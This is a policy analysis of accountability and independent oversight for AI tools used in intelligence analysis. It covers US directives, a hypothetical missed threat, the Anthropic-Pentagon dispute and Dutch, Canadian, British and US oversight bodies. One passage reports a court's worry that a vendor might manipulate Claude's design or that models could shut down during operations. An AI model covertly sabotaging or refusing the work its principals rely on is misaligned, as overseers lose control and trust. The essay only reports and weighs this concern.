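A separate directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), requires the analytic products it covers to include sourcing information, with limited exceptions. Analysts must add an endnote each time they cite a source directly.

On 2 December 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued new standards for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that the standards also cover generative AI tools. ODNI first issued the standards in 2017, before analysts commonly used such tools, according to Pangea Research. A sample citation from Babel Street, a company that sells software for open-source research, names the AI platform and includes the full prompt.

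Recording prompts would provide some of the record-keeping that Debora Pfaff proposed in *Studies in Intelligence*. However, an analyst might not cite an AI assistant if she used it only to think through a problem and took her facts from other reports.

Citations also leave out posts that the software ranked too low, and if the analyst wrote nothing about the subject, there is no product to examine. The current standard on citing AI tools came out a few weeks after NSM-25, but it belongs to Directive 206 and updates a 2017 standard, so Trump's decision to rescind the memorandum probably did not affect it.

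### One missed warning under these rules

Suppose the invented substation post reaches an intelligence agency in December 2026. The agency buys its triage tool from a vendor, whose latest update made it worse at Russian slang. The tool gives the post a very low score, and nobody opens it. On Thursday an analyst reports "no sign" of a planned attack on the power grid, and the power fails on Friday.

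Investigators would want to know what score the post received, which version of the model produced that score and who had opened the post. Directive 505 should help, because it requires agencies to be able to audit their AI and, as far as practicable, trace its outputs to its inputs. But the directive does not set a period for keeping low-ranked items, so the agency may have deleted the post or its score.

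The table sets out what the rules ask of each person or company.

| | Records | Review | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Sources, including AI tools she cites | AI findings that she uses | Her analysis and its outcomes |
| Supervisor | No separate duty for AI | No separate duty for AI | Their own decisions, like other staff |
| Agency's chief AI officer | Waivers and risky uses, on behalf of the agency | The tool, from introduction to removal | Running the process for inaccurate outputs |
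| Agency head | Each model's entry in the registry | Audits and continuing tests | Setting up these processes, and civil liberties under NSPM-11 |
| Vendor | What the contract requires | What the contract requires | Breaches of the contract |

The directive makes intelligence staff accountable for outcomes "derived from insights gleaned using AI", which makes the analyst the easiest person to blame, but the software gave her no insight about this post. It is fair to ask her why she wrote "no sign" instead of explaining what she had searched and how. Her supervisor should answer for approving those words and for whether the analyst had time to look beyond the alerts.

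The chief AI officer and the agency head bear more responsibility for the score itself. A very low score for a real threat is an inaccurate output, and the agency must have a process for handling such outputs. Tests for unexpected changes in performance might have exposed the faulty update if they had included Russian slang. But the directive lets each agency decide how often to run these tests, and the agency audits its own AI.

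The vendor's share of the responsibility depends on how the update reached the agency. Trump ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the vendor installed the update without telling anyone, it may have broken its contract. If the agency approved the update without testing it, the agency bears most of the responsibility.

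Under Biden's framework, if the agency had classed the tool as high-impact, it would also have had an impact assessment, test results from before deployment and evidence of training against overreliance. Oversight officials were supposed to document incidents and the lessons learned. The tool might still have missed the post, but investigators would have known which documents to ask for.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists another directive on the duty to warn. That directive would have made little difference in this case, because an agency can warn people only about a threat that someone there has recognised.

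Neither memorandum gives the power company, or anyone else harmed by the attack, a right to sue the government for breaking its rules. NSPM-11 sets no penalty for officials, only for companies, which can lose their contracts.

### Speed and command accountability

The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and left agencies dependent on single vendors, while competitors deployed AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. It wants agencies to have the most advanced models without delay. It says their use of AI is kept responsible by a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to those who carry out the mission.

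Holding agency heads responsible for their AI tools makes it harder to shift blame after a failure. Under Biden's framework, a chief AI officer, a governance board, an independent evaluator and a privacy officer could all examine the same tool, and each might blame the others if it failed. But agency heads can answer for the threats their tools miss only if somebody tells them how often the tools miss, and Trump dropped the framework's specific requirements for realistic testing before a replacement was ready.

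The memorandum also gives no example of a useful tool that Biden's safeguards delayed. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described how slow the agency's purchases were before he arrived in January 2025. This is poor evidence that the safeguards caused delays, because agencies did not have to apply them until April 2025.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that the new memorandum offers only "lip service" to rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that Biden's framework banned certain uses, identified those that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices. NSPM-11 has no such framework and gives agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties.

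Comparing the two texts supports this objection. EPIC is concerned about people the government might wrongly monitor, but the same change affects missed threats, because the framework also contained the requirements on realistic testing and overreliance. The objection would be much weaker if the overdue governance policy restored those requirements.

EPIC also criticises NSPM-11's phrase about the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too. The phrase cannot remove those rights, and the memorandum separately requires agencies to follow applicable law. But an agency that relied mainly on the memorandum for instructions might give noncitizens' rights less attention.

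*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. Both are more positive, but have reservations. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is trying to manage its dependence on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. He approves of combining speed with safeguards, but writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He wants Congress to put the accountability rules into law and pay for independent evaluation.

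Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the West Point experiment, finds "more continuity than change" between the two presidents' policies. Both wanted people to remain responsible for AI, and he considers some of Trump's changes common sense. He mainly doubts whether this administration will follow its own rules, given its view of executive power, so he wants Congress to watch it closely.

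Horowitz is right about the principles, but there is less continuity in the detail. An analyst's manager could have used Biden's framework as a checklist for a new triage tool, but could not use NSPM-11 that way because it leaves the equivalent instructions to documents that are still not public.

### Anthropic's limits on surveillance

Trump's rules on vendors followed a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

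The disagreement became public in February 2026, when Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The company refused to drop its limits. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

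Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Trump banned the whole government from using its products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The two designations led to two court cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she ruled the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and found that the company's products were not a meaningful threat to national security.

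On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that overly constrained models could shut down during important operations.

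The worry that a vendor could switch off its software applies to warning as well as to weapons. If a triage tool stopped working the night before an attack, analysts might get no warning. But a vendor can refuse in advance to support a particular use without being able to switch off its software later, and an agency can plan around a limit it knows about.

NSPM-11, signed while the dispute was in court, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists this among the orders with a 90-day deadline, though the memorandum sets no deadline for it. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, interprets the order as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention such limits directly, but it does forbid any company from being able to "prevent use of" a system. An agency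 head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

In NSPM-11, Trump forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance even where it might be legal. If an agency wanted to scan every public post by Americans for threats against power stations, and its lawyers approved, NSPM-11 would allow it, but Anthropic's limit might not. Neither of Anthropic's limits, as written, would have stopped an analyst from using Claude to sort foreign intelligence. Nguyen considers it unresolved whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on surveillance, but favors Congress.

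In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

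For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems. The NSA and several other intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, so any of their analysts who used Claude would have to switch to another model, and the agencies would have to measure the rate of missed threats again with the new model.

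## Independent oversight of intelligence agencies' AI tools

The American rules mostly leave agencies to check their own tools, and the inspectors general who examined Homeland Security and the FBI work inside the departments they inspect. Several countries also have oversight bodies outside the agencies, with access to secret files. In the Netherlands, one of these bodies examined how two intelligence services bought and used software for searching open sources.

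### What the Dutch services used

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence agency, the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), and a military one, the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD). An independent review committee, the CTIVD, checks whether both obey the law. The CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2022) covers their use of automated tools for open-source intelligence from mid-2020 to March 2021.

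An analyst enters a name or phone number, and the software searches hundreds of sources at once and shows how the results connect. The sources include news sites, social media, leaked user data, and location data gathered through advertisements in phone apps. Datasets that vendors compile can hold billions of data points. The committee calls the tools automated rather than AI, but they do much the same job as the American border agency's AI search tool.

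The AIVD had barely started using purchased tools. A team that looks for new threats was testing one and had used it in two operations, and the service's data analysts had used another several times. At the MIVD, a specialist department routinely used several. Dutch law requires permission to collect public information systematically, which means building up a more or less complete picture of some part of a person's private life. The MIVD used the tools for this kind of collection 73 times and the AIVD once.

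The AIVD evaluated its own tool and found it useful because staff could collect more data on a person in less time. That measures speed and volume, but does not show whether the team found threats it would otherwise have missed.

### Searches that found nothing

For the review, the committee interviewed staff, read internal policies and documents about the tools, and studied commercial products. It can also search the services' systems itself, as it did at the AIVD for a later report quoted in *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a set of questions in the lower house of parliament.

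The committee concentrated on how the services bought the open-source tools, because its early enquiries had shown that they gave too little thought to the law at that stage. It did not examine how analysts had used the tools in real cases. The services also did not always record open-source searches that found nothing, so the committee could not check whether staff had asked for permission when they needed it.

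The missing records would hamper an investigation of a missed threat even more. Suppose an analyst searches for the nickname of someone who later attacks a substation, and the tool finds nothing, although the attacker had posted threats under that name. If the service kept no record of the search, investigators could not tell whether the tool had failed or nobody had searched for the name.

### What the committee found

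Parliament wrote the 2017 intelligence law with ordinary searches of public websites in mind, not software that combines leaked data with data on people's movements. The committee asked for a clearer legal basis with stronger safeguards. It also objected to an AIVD policy that a single search for a target's name never counted as systematic, because one search could reveal a good deal about someone's private life. The MIVD had exempted "business information" about fighters from the rule, but dropped the exemption during the review.

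**Data quality.** Neither service had properly assessed the reliability of the data before using the tools. Some vendors are reluctant to explain where their data comes from. Staff who doubted a result checked it with another tool or source, and they recorded the sources in their reports. These are good habits, but two vendors may have bought the same leaked data, and then the second tool would return the same error.

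The services had carefully assessed whether the tools were useful and whether using them could expose staff or operations. They had not set criteria in advance for choosing a tool or weighed its effect on privacy. They did ensure that nobody acted against a person based only on a search result.

The committee concluded that the services did not understand the tools or their sources well enough to comply with the law, and that unlawful conduct was "highly likely". In their reply, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en Defensie* (2022), the responsible ministers emphasised that the committee had found no unlawful conduct and one case of carelessness. Both statements can be true, because the committee had not examined the searches in which unlawful conduct would have occurred.

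### What changed afterwards

The ministers accepted all the recommendations. They also promised to apply the permission rule to commercial data, which the law did not require. In November 2022 the services began a pilot to assess the risks of their tools.

Eleven months later, the committee reported the results in a letter, CTIVD's *Uitkomsten pilot afweging tools OSINT* (2023). The services had become more aware of the risks and had written a framework for assessing them, but had taken measures to reduce them for only some of the tools. The committee gave the services twelve weeks to compile a complete list of their tools and assess every one. A service needs such a list to measure how many threats its tools miss.

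The clearer legal basis depends on a revision of the 2017 law, which was still unfinished in July 2026. That month the government published another CTIVD report, this one on bulk datasets, which mostly contain data about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, summarises the report as finding that too many people have access to too much data and that the services keep it for too long.

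The committee again found the logs inadequate, this time those recording which staff had seen which data. It also recommended looking into software that traces data from its origin to its final use. In their reply, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026), the ministers agreed to improve the logs and investigate tracing. Tracing would show which data contributed to a warning. Like the audit logs that Pfaff proposed, it would help explain a missed threat only if it also covered data that nobody used.

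The ministers rejected a recommendation for rules on when to assess datasets together. The committee had argued that combining results from several datasets, as analysts can do, may intrude on privacy more than any one dataset does. The ministers replied that assessing datasets together could put nearly harmless ones under strict controls. The disagreement is hard to settle because combining datasets is also how analysts connect scattered signs of a threat.

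### Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) opened a review of AI across the country's security work in October 2025. NSIRA told ministers in its notification letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI, and look for gaps. It has a legal right to all the departments' information except cabinet confidences, and said it might inspect some technical systems itself. The review was still in progress when NSIRA last updated its status in December 2025.

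The Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned to start a pilot of AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) could ask the service to measure how much its staff miss without the tools, which is much harder to do once everyone uses them.

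Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, carries out more oversight in advance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for an intrusive method, such as interception, normally needs a judicial commissioner's approval before it takes effect. The commissioner's inspectors later check how agencies used their powers. A warrant covers the data an agency may obtain or keep, but not the software that ranks it. An agency could therefore have a judge's approval for all its datasets and still search them with a tool that nobody outside the agency has tested.

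The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed two Democratic members and the Democratic chair also left, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reports that without a quorum the board cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it has already approved.

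A judge ruled in May 2025 that the two removals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the ruling while the government appealed. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court thought the government would probably win because the law that created the board does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. The case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board members.

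The board has continued to publish staff reports, and the closest to the Dutch review is PCLOB's *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). In it, the FBI disclosed that it uses AI tools from Clearview AI, Babel Street and ZeroFox, according to MLex's *US privacy board details AI tools used by FBI in counterterrorism efforts* (2025). The Dutch committee's public report did not identify the products the services used. But the American project took more than eight years. The Dutch committee's report, completed nearly four years before the American one, had mentioned the project as under way.

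| | What it can see | When it reviews | Do its findings bind? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Staff, documents and systems | Mostly during or after use | Mostly not, but since 2024 it has had binding powers over some cyber operations | A report, with secret details in an appendix |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Everything except cabinet confidences | Mostly after use | No, but agencies must respond | Reports without the secret parts |
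| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Britain) | Staff, documents and systems | Before use for warrants, then through inspections | Yes for warrants, no for most inspection findings | An annual report, from which the prime minister can remove material |
| PCLOB (United States) | Classified files | Mostly after use | No | An abbreviated report |

### Have any of them examined missed threats?

None of the four oversight bodies appears to have published a miss rate for an AI tool. They mainly check that agencies obey the law and respect privacy, though two have examined warning in other ways.

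After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the CTIVD reviewed what the Dutch services had known about the danger to airliners. It found that the services had no information pointing to a specific threat to civil aviation. The review examined a possible missed warning, but it covered a single case and followed a disaster.

In the autumn of 2026, PCLOB's staff reported that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity" and does little to determine where resources go, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. This finding concerns the effectiveness of the ranking process, not how the bureau's software scores tips.

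Section 702 is a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. FBI searches of that data for information on Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In an April 2026 report on the law, the staff also warned that failing to search "could lead to a failure to identify threats", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

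The warning is reasonable, but the number of searches does not measure how many threats the FBI missed. Most of the searches the bureau dropped may have been useless, and it has admitted to improper searches about people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member who favours the intelligence agencies. Her board later criticised the FBI, which is some evidence that the board does not approve everything, but it criticised the bureau's effectiveness, not its intrusion on people's rights.

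A tool can pass a legal review and still miss threats. The AIVD could list a tool's sources, limit who used it and obtain every permission, and the tool might still misread the slang in the substation post. The law requires the services to promote accurate and complete data, so the Dutch committee's questions about data quality might reveal the fault, but not how often it occurred.

### Secrecy, speed and logs

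Agencies have good reasons to keep some details secret. If a review revealed that a tool seldom recognised threats in a certain dialect, plotters could use that dialect. The Dutch committee therefore put details of the services' methods in a classified appendix, but said that the public report included any unlawful conduct described there. PCLOB (2025) released a shorter version of its report on open-source tools and explained that the full report had gone to the White House, Congress and the agencies. According to beSpacific's *Use Of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, agencies check the board's reports for accuracy and secret material before publication. A reviewer could treat miss rates similarly, by giving the agency the results for each language and telling the public whether the agency measures misses and whether the overall rate is improving.

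The argument about speed is partly about the work of keeping records. The Dutch ministers wrote that better logging would require changes to computer systems, which take time and staff, and that administrative pressure makes human errors more likely. British agencies argued that needing full warrants for widely available datasets slowed their work, including the training of machine-learning models. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

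The Dutch committee argues that early checks also help operations, because a service that knows its tool is lawful can keep using it. It also pointed out that a service has little influence over logging in a commercial product. The best time to ask for logs is therefore before signing the contract. Reviewers also have to be quick, because the CIA can adopt a new model within days, and a review that takes eight years will mostly describe software that has since changed. Continuous access to an agency's logs and test results would suit AI oversight better than occasional large reports.

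### Keeping innocent people's data to count misses

Investigators may want to search unflagged posts after an attack, but keeping those posts can conflict with the privacy rules that oversight bodies enforce. The Dutch ministers make a similar case for keeping bulk data. They say it helps the services identify suspects, rule out people with no link to a foreign state or terrorist group, and recognise new threats. But a service could use that argument to keep almost anything, since any post might turn out to matter.

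Suppose the filter from the first worked example screens 1,000,000 posts a month, misses one of 20 threats each month, and produces scores that follow the same bell curves as before. The table shows what the agency could preserve by keeping unflagged posts for a year.

| Unflagged posts kept for a year | Number of posts | Missed threats among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.9 million | 12 |
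| The 1% that scored closest to the threshold | 119,000 | about 5 |
| A random 1% | 119,000 | 0.1 |

The agency could delete 99% of the unflagged posts by keeping only those closest to the threshold, but it might delete the coded threats too.

The agency could also delete the text but keep each post's score, the software version and a scrambled form of the post's web address. After an attack, investigators who recovered the attacker's posts from his phone or the platform could scramble the posts' addresses the same way and look up the scores. The records would still be personal data, because anyone with the scrambling key could check whether the agency had screened a particular person's posts. An oversight body could hold the key and release it only for an investigation.

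Planted test threats avoid most of the conflict, because the agency has to keep only posts its testers invented. An oversight body could write the posts itself and not tell the agency when they would arrive, so staff could not prepare. NSIRA's right to inspect technical systems might be a starting point, but inserting false threats into a live warning system goes well beyond inspection. Such tests would probably need the agency's consent and a senior officer who knew about each one.
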